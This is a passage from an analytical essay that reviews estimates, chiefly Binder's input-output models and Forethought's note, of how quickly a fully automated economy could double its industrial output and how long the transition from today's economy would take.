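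Importing the last few percent works well only while the factory stays small. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) agrees that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure. But as lunar industry grew exponentially, so would its need for chips, and within a few decades even tiny chips would cost too much to launch. The Moon would then need its own chip-making machines. Human labour would run short in Binder's economy for the same reason. If the economy doubles every year, a constant share of it also doubles every year and eventually outgrows any fixed supply, whether of imported chips or of electricians.

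Later designs still leave out much the same parts. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) found that a space probe could in theory make every part of itself, but proposed bringing circuits, power cables and laser components from Earth because the machines that make them are so large and complex. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) expects robots to build towers and tanks well before they can manufacture the active components inside them, and warns that spare steel cannot replace missing actuators, electronics or drugs.

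*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the need for closure favours simplicity over sophistication. On Earth, an economy that accepted slower chips and cruder motors would presumably need fewer specialists, but its machines would also be less capable of replacing them.

### The smallest population

A factory may never reach closure, because each new machine may require further new machines. The NASA team worked out that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part to make it. If the average is half a new part, 1,000 parts lead to 500 more, then 250, and the total settles at 2,000. Present industry, with people in it, makes all its own machines, so some finite set of machines must be enough. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

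No one seems to have published a trade-by-trade count of the people such an economy would need. Old plans for nearly unmanned factories give some idea for a single site. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese government study from the 1970s that planned a factory to make about 2,000 different parts. Ten people would run it around the clock, about 1.3 percent of the usual staff of about 750. They also report that Fanuc expected to run a new robot factory with 100 supervisors in its first year and, after five years, with less than a tenth of the normal workforce. These were plans, and they left out suppliers' workers. A factory that moved its maintenance staff to a contractor would look more automated by this measure, even if the same people did the same work.

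Estimates for whole populations mostly come from people interested in settling other planets. In 2020, the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people could survive on Mars without further supplies. He compared the working time survival would require with the time the settlers would have, and took into account that larger groups can share tools and tasks. The result depends heavily on how much work he assumed each task would take. His settlers would also live with much simpler technology and would not make advanced chips.

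The science-fiction writer Charles Stross asked in 2010 how many people it takes to maintain present technology, and guessed between 100 million and a billion. That is at least 900,000 times Salotti's figure, mainly because Stross wanted to keep all of modern industry. He based his guess on today's industrial regions, where rival companies duplicate one another's work and many people make things that a smaller society could do without. He also assumed the automation of 2010. His lower figure is still a reminder that a society of 100 million might struggle to maintain every trade without help from machines.

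A better estimate would have to include training. Suppose an industry needs 200 people who can repair a certain machine, and each works for 40 years. Five new ones must then qualify every year, and somebody has to teach them. If modern industry has 50,000 specialities of this kind, it needs 10 million specialists, plus the people who raise and support them. The figures of 200 and 50,000 are only illustrations. The number of specialities is the harder one to find out, because many have no name outside the companies that depend on them.

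## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

If machines could do every job in production, including the repairs and odd jobs people still do, growth would depend on how quickly mines, steelworks and factories could produce more mines, steelworks and factories, and no longer on the number of workers. Binder estimates this speed from US government statistics on what industries buy and own.

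### What industries buy from one another

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft makers buy the aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging because the country was switching from war to peace, but predicting needs over five years of modest growth is much easier than predicting them through repeated doubling.

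Everything an industry makes in a year has to go somewhere. Other industries use some of it up, as carmakers do with steel. Some replaces worn-out equipment, some becomes additional equipment, and the rest goes to households or abroad. In symbols, this material balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* × (yearly increase in *x*) + *c* + *e*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* gives the amount of each good an industry uses up per unit of its own output, and *D* gives the amount it needs each year to replace what wears out. *B* gives the buildings and machines it must own per unit of yearly output. *c* is household consumption, and *e* is exports.

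To find the fastest possible growth, set *c* and *e* to zero, so that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the yearly increase in *x* is *gx*, and the balance becomes

*x* − *Ax* − *Dx* = *gBx*

The left side is what remains after industry has replaced everything it used up or wore out. The right side is the new plant it needs to grow at rate *g*. The highest *g* that satisfies this equation is the maximum growth rate, called the Von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

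### An economy of steel and machines

A made-up economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes steel, the other makes machines, and labour is free. A plant that makes one tonne of steel a year consists of one machine in a building made with a tonne of steel. A plant that makes one machine a year is built the same way. Each new machine also takes a tonne of steel to make, and nothing wears out.

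If the economy makes *s* tonnes of steel and *m* machines a year, it has *s* + *m* plants, which contain that many tonnes of steel and that many machines. To grow at rate *g*, it needs *g*(*s* + *m*) more of each. The balances are therefore

steel: *s* = *m* + *g*(*s* + *m*)

machines: *m* = *g*(*s* + *m*)

The second equation gives *g*(*s* + *m*) = *m*. Substituting this into the first gives *s* = 2*m*, so the economy must make two tonnes of steel for every machine. The second equation then becomes *m* = 3*gm*, so *g* is one third. The economy grows by 33 percent a year and doubles in about 2.1 years.

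Other mixes grow more slowly because one of the two goods runs short. Suppose the economy has 300 plants:

| Steel plants | Machine plants | Steel left for buildings | New machines | New plants | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| 250 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 17% |

In the first row, machines pile up with no buildings to put them in. In the last row, the economy has steel for 200 buildings but machines for only 50. With hundreds of industries, a computer has to do the algebra, but there is still one best mix and one maximum growth rate, by the Perron-Frobenius theorem.

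In the same example, if a tenth of all buildings and machines wore out each year, 30 of the 100 new ones would be replacements, and growth would fall to 23 percent. If people instead took half of the surplus for themselves, growth would fall to 17 percent. Running the plants at night as well would double their output and raise growth to 67 percent.

Construction time also matters. If a new plant took a year to build, the plants opening today would come from the surplus of a year ago, when the economy was smaller. Growth would then satisfy

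*g* = ⅓ × *e*^(−*gT*)

where *T* is the construction lag in years. With a lag of one year, growth falls from 33 to 26 percent.

### The result for American industry

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's series, solves this problem for 398 US industries. It uses tables from 2017, the most recent at this level of detail, and official figures on the equipment and buildings that industries own. Binder also adds $7.1 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private industry could not run without them. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the maximum growth rate would be 0.61 a year, enough to double output in 1.1 years.

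That is about 20 times as fast as today's world economy doubles. Binder explains that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and that most of its investment only replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless today because there would be nobody to staff them.

Automated labour would require robots and data centers, so Binder adds them to the table as two more industries, with their own needs for steel, chips and power. Binder again assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces about four people, who would each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing a dollar of yearly physical labour therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. Every job, physical or mental, also needs computing. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a million billion operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight AI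 chips could replace about 130 workers. It costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, or about 5 cents per dollar of yearly labour it replaces.

This table adds the effects one at a time:

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present working hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Emergency utilization | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
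| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New plant takes time to build | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Emergency utilization is the output that plants could sustain in a national emergency, running day and night and stopping only for maintenance and similar needs. Robots could presumably keep such hours all the time. The extra output nearly offsets the next three changes, so the result before consumption, 0.59, is close to the starting figure of 0.61. If plants kept their present hours, the same costs and delays would lower the rate to 0.45, a doubling time of 1.5 years.

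The price of robots and computing makes little difference at Binder's central estimates, but those estimates could be far too low. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency utilization would be 0.46 per year instead of 0.79, and the economy would take 1.5 years to double instead of 0.9. Binder later wrote that a tenfold price increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Fragile robots would slow growth in the same way as expensive ones.

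The mining step allows for poorer ores and the cost of moving away from fossil fuels, though running everything on solar or nuclear power would slow growth by more than this step assumes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also assumes an average delay of one month before equipment becomes useful and six months before structures do. Builders add materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction, and many factories are already built that fast. Much longer delays would slow growth without stopping it. If the delays were two years for structures and six months for equipment, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before any allowance for mining.

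Consumption is the least certain step because it depends on what people and governments choose. The table's last row implies that they reinvest a little over half of what they could. Binder expects competition to push that share up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, one that reinvested everything would be producing about twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half. In a later article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is shorter than the table's 2.2 years, apparently because it starts from a maximum rate of about 0.83, before depletion and delays.

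### An economy of builders

Like the steel-and-machines economy, the 398-industry model grows fastest with one particular mix of industries, which is very different from today's. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centers 0.5 percent.

When this economy doubles, it therefore has twice as many steelworks and machine tools, but not necessarily more hospitals. It is more like an economy with no people than one that serves eight billion. Today's economy has a very different mix of industries, so its first doubling would take longer than the maximum growth rate suggests.

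Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The data for Britain and Ireland are unreliable, but in the other countries the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. At the German rate, output would double in 1.8 years. These results suggest that American industry is not unusual among rich countries. Binder found no reliable data for China, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

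Economic theory supports the general conclusion. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this change, but might not be enough on its own to cause it.

### Leaner factories and older methods

American factories in 2017 used methods suited to expensive labour and cheap capital, but in a robot-run economy labour would be cheap and capital scarce. Binder therefore recalculated the maximum growth rate for other production methods, again at emergency utilization.

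The safest change is to remove whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With faster construction, this raises the rate to 0.88, so that the economy doubles in a little over nine months. Three further changes are more speculative:

- AGI could manage ordinary plants more like the best ones. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90 percent of its rivals gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that better management and equipment could close about a third of the gap.
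- Builders could make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billion-fold over the life of a 30-year machine, so most of that life would be worth almost nothing to the buyer.
- Factories could use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would supply labour for about 8 percent of a present wage.

With all four changes, the rate is between 1.28 and 1.41, and the economy doubles in about six months. The upper figure depends on how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment. Binder took those limits from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them.

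Historical tables provide firmer evidence that industry could manage with less capital. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of the US economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed to make each tonne of steel. If robots were cheap, a 1947 mill with many workers and few machines would suit the economy better than a modern mill.

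Binder then used a computer program to choose the best method for each product from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across some of those years. Using only products that can be compared in physical units such as tonnes, and removing what exists for human workers, gives a rate of 1.12, or a doubling in about seven months. Adding the less certain comparisons, better management and cheaper equipment raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84, or a doubling in less than five months.

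Binder's central estimate is that a fully automated industry would grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months. If people consumed half of the surplus, doubling would take eight to 16 months.

The faster estimates also depend more on quick construction. In the steel-and-machines example, a one-year lag lowers annual growth from 33 to 26 percent. If the economy could otherwise grow at 138 percent a year, the same lag would halve the rate. Binder's figures assume that AGI eliminates all delays from permits and other regulation and builds everything as fast as the quickest known projects. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of poorer ores for the new methods. The nine-month figure is therefore better supported than the four-month one.

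### A rougher estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reaches a similar answer with only two numbers. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The note mistakenly prints billions instead of trillions, and its summary table has the formula upside down. The time that factories need to produce as much value as their own capital is the capital divided by the yearly value:

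5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

Forethought takes this as the doubling time, about two years. That would be right only if new capital produced nothing until the two years were over. If new factories start work as soon as they exist, capital compounds at 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in 0.69 / 0.48 = 1.4 years, about eight months sooner than Forethought's estimate.

Wear offsets part of that reduction in doubling time. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would be 0.38 a year and the doubling time 1.8 years. The method also counts the value produced by bakeries and clothing factories as if it were machine tools, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on. Binder's tables deal with both problems.

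Forethought lowers its two-year estimate to roughly a year or less because it expects highly intelligent AI to double or quadruple factory productivity. It assumes that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robots and the time needed to build plants.

A second method calculates how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked three times the hours of a labourer earning $40,000 a year, and was twice as productive per hour, would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. However, doubling the number of robots that quickly would also require new factories to make them. If a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, but robots double every year, the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because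 AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots.

The similar results support Binder's estimate less than they seem to, because Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting the factory method, and both estimates use data from the same US agency. Forethought also calls its work a rough research note, and one passage puts the first doubling time at a few years, not about one.

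Forethought adds that growth should speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of output. If robots followed the same pattern, the first three doublings might take a year each and the next three half a year each. The number of robots would then grow 64-fold in 4.5 years, instead of the six years it would take with Binder's yearly doubling, which assumes no such learning.

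### What the tables average away

Each of the 398 industries in the table averages over many products. The data on capital are coarser, since US agencies report capital for only about 70 groups of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output. It therefore treats an advanced chip plant, one of the most expensive kinds of factory in the world, as needing no more capital per dollar of output than other electronics factories.

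Binder also models the robot industry as a blend, weighting the purchases of machinery makers at 40 percent, electronics at 30 percent, motor vehicles at 20 percent and electrical equipment at 10 percent. This blend can't show a shortage of precision gearboxes, which Denain and Rivière expect to be the tightest limit on robot production.

Binder points out that coarser tables give lower growth estimates. The 45-industry table puts the US rate at 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed one, because averaging hides products that need little capital. More detail might raise the estimate again, but the higher figure would hold only if industry could expand every essential product that fast. If one product among thousands could grow by only 10 percent a year, and nothing could replace it, an economy that needed it in fixed proportion would eventually slow to 10 percent. This limit would not appear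 in the table if the product belonged to a fast-growing industry.

The model also treats the economy as closed, so in effect it assumes that American plants could make everything the country imports, using American methods. It further assumes that machines can do every task, so it leaves out the limits that any remaining human work would set.

### The objection about chips

Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for a hidden bottleneck. Chipmakers print the finest patterns on them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which weigh 180 tons and cost about $300 million each. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* adds that even an AI with perfect analytical ability would need test runs on real wafers to keep defects down, because thousands of production steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully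 understand.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that EUV machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2030. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Patel puts the possible ceiling at enough new computing each year to draw 200 gigawatts of electricity.

In an online reply to a reader, posted as djbinder, Binder doubted that chips would hold back an economy already set up for fast growth. Binder argued that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that building more chip plants could compensate for long construction times. If plants take two years to build and the economy doubles every year, investors have to start building for an economy four times the present size. That would be affordable if chips really were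 a small share of the capital needed.

The computing figures give Binder some support. At 130 workers per server, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 28 million servers. Each server uses about 12 kilowatts, so together they would need around 330 gigawatts, less than two years of production at Patel's ceiling. Newer chips that do more work per watt would need less power.

This result depends on the estimate of how much computing the brain does, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If a worker's job took ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, making the servers needed would take nearly 17 years at that ceiling. Binder acknowledges that growth could slow greatly if running AI cost a thousand times more, but expects that cost to keep falling.

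Even at the central estimate, doubling the amount of work in the following year would take another 330 gigawatts of computing, so the ceiling of 200 would have to rise. More spending could not raise it if ASML and its suppliers were unable to make the necessary machines, even though those machines are a small share of total cost. Gearboxes are also a small part of industry, but a shortage of them could hold back robot production.

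Binder's reply is therefore persuasive about cost but leaves open how fast chipmakers could expand. The estimate of four to eight months also assumes that AGI makes most production cycles three times faster, which would cut the time a wafer spends in an advanced chip plant from 90 days to 30. Binder admits to not having investigated chips in detail and says a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. It might be easier to expand production of older types of chip, which don't need EUV machines, but they would use more power for the same work.

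### A speed limit

The maximum growth rate depends on the production methods used. Better technology could raise it, and an actual economy could grow far more slowly. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the stronger claim that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. But full automation would not guarantee fast growth. If the owners of a fully automated economy with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year reinvested only a tenth of what they could, it would grow about 6 percent a year and take almost 12 years to double its output.

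Owners might choose to consume more once most people had what they wanted, but reaching that point could take several doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. At 2.2 years per doubling, a tenfold increase would take a little over seven years.

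## How long the first doubling would take from today's economy

A fully automated industry could double in about a year only if it already had the right mix of factories, and today's economy doesn't. Machinery and primary metals are prominent in the fastest-growing mix but are tiny parts of US output, which includes plenty of restaurant meals, haircuts and medical care. Those two industries would have to grow many times over before the whole economy could double every year.

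The imaginary economy of steel and machines grows fastest with two steel plants for every machine plant. If it starts with nine steel plants per machine plant, machines are scarce, so its planners put every new machine into machine plants until the ratio falls to two to one.

| Year | Steel plants at the start | Machine plants at the start | Growth in all plants during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
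| 1 | 270 | 30 | 10% |
| 2 | 270 | 60 | 18% |
| 3 | 270 | 120 | 31% |
| 4 | 340 | 170 | 33% |

The number of machine plants doubles in each of the first two years, while steelmaking doesn't grow. From the fourth year, the economy grows at its maximum rate. Steel output takes more than four years to double for the first time and about half as long to double again.

### An automated sector that starts from nothing

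A simple formula gives a first estimate for a real economy. Suppose investors build a separate sector that needs no workers and reinvests everything it makes, so that its capital *K* grows at a rate *g*. The rest of the economy also gives it a share *s* of national output *Y* each year:

yearly increase in *K* = *gK* + *sY*

If the sector starts with nothing and the old economy stays the same size, then after *t* years

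*K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Let *k* be the ratio of capital to yearly output. The automated sector then makes *K*/*k* a year. It matches the old economy, so that total output has doubled, when *K* equals *kY*. Solving for the time gives

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

Binder takes 13 percent, the share of US output that now goes into structures, equipment and housing, as a rough upper limit for *s*. Most of the rest is consumer goods and services, which a robot factory could not use. The next table assumes *k* is 3, roughly the US ratio if homes count as capital.

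| Growth rate of the automated sector | Years if it receives 13% | Years if it receives 1% | Years if it receives 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 a year | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

In the middle row, which is close to the maximum growth rate of American industry, cutting the share from 13 to 0.1 percent, a 130-fold reduction, makes the wait less than three times as long. The share matters little because the automated sector soon pays for most of its own growth. Its reinvestment overtakes the outside money after 1.2 years, whatever the share. Halving the share therefore means the sector must double about one more time, which takes 1.2 years, and 0.1 percent is only about seven halvings below 13 percent.

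The choice of *k* makes only about a year's difference here. The *k* used in the table includes homes, which don't make machines, so a lower figure may be more appropriate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* values American industry's plant and the public infrastructure it depends on at about $34 trillion, or 1.7 times the country's GDP in 2017. With that ratio, the two waits in the middle row fall from 4.5 to 3.6 years and from 12.5 to 11.5 years.

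The share matters far more for the smaller target of an economy that serves 100 million people, because a small sector depends mostly on what it receives from outside. If the whole world followed this path, an automated sector a twentieth the size of today's economy could make roughly the volume of goods those people would need. In the middle row, reaching that size would take less than a year with a share of 13 percent, but 7.5 years with a share of 0.1 percent.

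The formula has two obvious faults. It assumes that investors divert the whole 13 percent, but then the old economy would shrink because it would have nothing to replace its worn-out buildings and machines. It also treats all investment as interchangeable, although house builders cannot quickly switch to making machine tools.

### The transition industry by industry

Binder therefore modelled the transition using the 2017 input-output tables, with American industry grouped into 71 sectors because the full 398 made the calculation too slow. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's plant to use and what new plant to build. No sector can produce more than its plant allows. The planner can invest only what remains after industry has replaced what it used up and people have consumed their share.

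Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels throughout, so living standards don't change and all the extra output goes into more plant.

The fastest growth path depends little on what the planner ultimately wants to produce. According to the turnpike theorem, the fastest way to make a large quantity of electricity or shoes is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep it for most of the time, and switch to the desired product near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey may go out of the way to reach a motorway.

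Because sectors grow at different speeds, the economy doesn't double on any single date. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of its size, since everything needs energy. The columns give the number of years until utilities produce two, four and eight times as much as today:

| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present working hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
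| Robots and computing cost money, present working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing cost money, emergency utilization | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At present working hours, and with robots and computing at their estimated cost, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. The maximum growth rate in this coarser model is 0.53 a year, which doubles the economy every 1.3 years, so growth is close to its maximum by the third doubling.

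Running existing plants at emergency utilization cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, partly because they immediately produce more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses official figures that show American utilities running at 73 percent of capacity. Using the rest would raise their output by 37 percent (1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.37) without new power stations. Factories that worked through the night could use some of this spare capacity, but grid operators need part of it for hot afternoons and breakdowns. The 2.4-year figure therefore looks optimistic even before accounting for construction delays.

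At emergency utilization, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière's component-by-component estimate leads to a similar total for the fourth year. If production doubled every year after reaching 7.5 million humanoids in 2030, makers would have built 22.5 million by the end of 2031, four years after the assumed jump in demand. The agreement suggests that Binder's early robot numbers are not absurd, although the model cannot represent a shortage of gearboxes.

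### Why machinery doubles in months and electricity doesn't

Machinery and primary metals double within months in Binder's model. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities take longest.

Machinery is such a small industry that diverting a modest amount of resources can double it, but it also has to grow more than any other industry. Suppose total output has doubled, the old economy still makes everything it makes today, and the new half has the mix of industries that grows fastest. For every $100 of today's total output, machinery output would then rise from $1.10 to $18.20. That is more than a 16-fold increase, or four doublings, in the time the whole economy takes to double once. These figures are only a rough guide because relative prices would change during such a boom.

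Households and existing businesses use most of the electricity generated today, so a planner who has promised to keep living standards constant can't redirect that power to new steelworks. Generation is already a large industry and needs a great deal of capital for each dollar of electricity, so doubling it means building an enormous amount of plant. The machine tools that would help build that plant are scarce at the start.

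### Converting what already exists

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in industries such as retail, health care and commercial property, which the fastest-growing mix of industries barely needs. Binder tested whether converting some of these assets could speed up the transition. In this version of the model, the planner can demolish any sector's capital and recover a fraction of its value as materials, reusable machines or ready-made buildings.

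Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, conversion brings the doubling of electricity forward by a few months at most. Most existing buildings are in use, so the planner can't take them without lowering living standards. Much of the rest is housing, which is little use when the planner needs industrial equipment such as rolling mills. Asking people to wait for new cars and refrigerators makes almost no difference either, because durable goods are less than 2 percent of consumption.

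This is consistent with the evidence that a company can start making robots much sooner by converting a car plant. One industry can take over another's buildings, but there are no buildings outside the economy for the whole economy to take over. An empty shopping centre would also need machines and electricity before it could make anything.

### Construction delays and saving

If construction delays are much like those in Binder's estimate of the maximum growth rate, the average lag across all capital is 0.3 to 0.5 years. This lag lengthens the first doubling time at emergency utilization from 2.4 years to about four.

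The share of output that people save and invest matters less than one might expect. With consumption fixed at today's level, that share passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth, and Binder accepts that no real society would hold consumption down for so long. Other versions of the model therefore limit investment to a fixed share of output, while still preventing consumption from falling below today's level. This table gives the years until electricity and other utilities double at emergency utilization:

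| Largest share of output invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Investing more than about 70 percent of output hardly speeds up the first doubling, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. Even if people consumed 80 percent of output, utilities would double in under six years without a lag. Binder concludes that four to five years is the most plausible range.

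Low saving slows growth more after the first doubling, because the right factories then exist and growth depends more on how much of the factories' output people are willing to reinvest. With a half-year lag, the second doubling takes 2.3 years if people invest half of output and 3.2 years if they invest 30 percent.

People could also insist that their consumption rise straight away. In the model this is impossible for some products, because the sectors that make them already send their entire surplus to consumers and have nothing left to expand with. But after a year of preparation, consumption could grow fairly quickly, and the first doubling would still take only about 3.2 years without a lag.

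### If automation took 15 years

Binder measures the time to the first doubling from when machines can do every task at a competitive cost. The doubling would take much longer if automation spread gradually.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) assumes that automation takes 15 years in the richest economies, starting slowly, speeding up, and slowing again for the last tasks. Annual growth rises with the share of tasks automated, from 2 percent to 18 percent once machines do everything. Under these assumptions, output doubles about 11 years into the period. If growth were 18 percent from the start, output would double in 3.9 years, so gradual automation accounts for about seven of the 11 years.

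The 15 years are a judgement that Latham-Proença holds loosely, allowing a few years for software-based work and about another decade for factories, power, logistics and regulation. The 18 percent comes from a model by the economists Korinek and Suh. In a fully automated economy,

growth = investment share × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

In Korinek and Suh's model, people invest 56 percent of output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year, and a tenth of capital wears out annually. The economy therefore grows at 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18, or 18 percent a year. If people reinvested everything, it would grow at 40 percent a year, close to Binder's rate for Germany. Much of the apparent disagreement about full automation therefore comes from how much people consume. But Binder's figure is more informative about factories and mines, because Binder calculated the productivity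 of capital from industrial statistics, whereas Korinek and Suh assumed it.

Fast growth might also begin before automation is complete. In simulations by Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. With three added constraints, including that displaced workers can't move to other tasks, output grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent. However, their model leaves out the robots needed for manual work, and they consider its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 far too high to be plausible.

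History suggests that partial automation delivers less growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American business had automated no new tasks after 1950, it would have lost 87 percent of its growth through 2023 in total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Improving the machines that did already automated tasks would have achieved little. A build-out that automated factories but still had to wait for human electricians would presumably achieve little too.

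### The perfect planner

Binder's planner knows from the first day that full automation works, and never builds the wrong factory. Without that knowledge, investors in the steel-and-machines economy might have copied the existing mix of nine steel plants for every machine plant. Growth would then have stayed at 10 percent a year instead of rising to 33 percent.

Real investors would have to rely on prices and forecasts. Binder expects them to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods at first, bring idle factories back into use and perhaps draw more people into factory jobs. High machinery prices would encourage investors to make more machines, but would also make many household purchases more expensive. Living standards might therefore fall during the early years, which the model doesn't allow them to do.

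An ideal planner can also be a poor guide to how much people actually invest. Potlogea and Ho used Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, which is described in *GATE* (2025). In that model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The Stargate project, one of the largest AI building plans at the time, involved $500 billion over several years. Potlogea and Ho then assumed that developers would capture only part of the benefits of their research, and that investors saw a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The figure fell only to about 15 percent of world output, and they could not fully explain the remaining gap. Investors may be too cautious, or they may see costs that the model omits.

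The seed formula suggests that cautious investors would delay the doubling by years rather than decades, provided they built the right things. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the doubling would take 4.5 years if the automated sector received 13 percent of output, and 8.7 years if it received 1 percent.

*GATE* does include one obstacle that Binder's transition model omits: adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. These costs are steep for computing because, as Epoch AI explains, producing many chips in a short time makes each additional chip much more expensive. In Binder's model, a sector can absorb new plant at any speed without wasting more of it, as long as other sectors can supply the materials.

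*The AI Industrial Explosion* also bases its more detailed lags on how long workers take to make something, leaving out the time an order spends waiting. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but a customer may wait years for one. The model accounts for part of that wait because it caps each sector's output at its capacity. But it has only 71 sectors, so it can't represent transformers being scarcer than other electrical equipment. The first power stations would need transformers before new transformer factories had opened.

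### Trade, existing projects and better methods

Fixing net exports overstates the doubling time if America automates alone, because it could import extra machine tools from Japan and Germany. If every country tried to expand at once, there would be few to spare. Fixing net exports can also understate the doubling time, because it lets America expand production of goods it now mostly imports as if it already had the suppliers and know-how. China could probably double sooner than America, because it devotes much more of its economy to metals, machinery and construction and so would start closer to the fastest-growing mix.

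The lagged calculations are slightly too pessimistic about the first months because they leave out plants already under construction when the transition starts, which would keep opening. By the time AGI arrives, companies may also have moved a good deal of investment into robots, chips and power, which would shorten the rest of the transition.

People working under AI direction could increase output before there were enough robots. Forethought guesses that AI instructions might double what each worker produces, better organisation might triple what companies produce, and more people moving into manual work might double output again, or about tenfold in total. Binder's transition doesn't include this boost. Some of the gain could come quickly, since a disorganised building site may need a better plan more than another crane. But a tenfold increase in physical output would still need far more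 electricity, and therefore more power stations.

Binder also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Methods suited to cheap robot labour could roughly double the maximum growth rate, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, though existing plants would keep their old methods until rebuilt. In the seed formula, with 13 percent of output going to the automated sector, doubling the growth rate from 0.6 to 1.2 a year shortens the wait from 4.5 years to 2.8. That saving is much smaller than the delay of about seven years in Latham-Proença's model when automation is spread over 15 years.

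## Power, materials, buildings and freight

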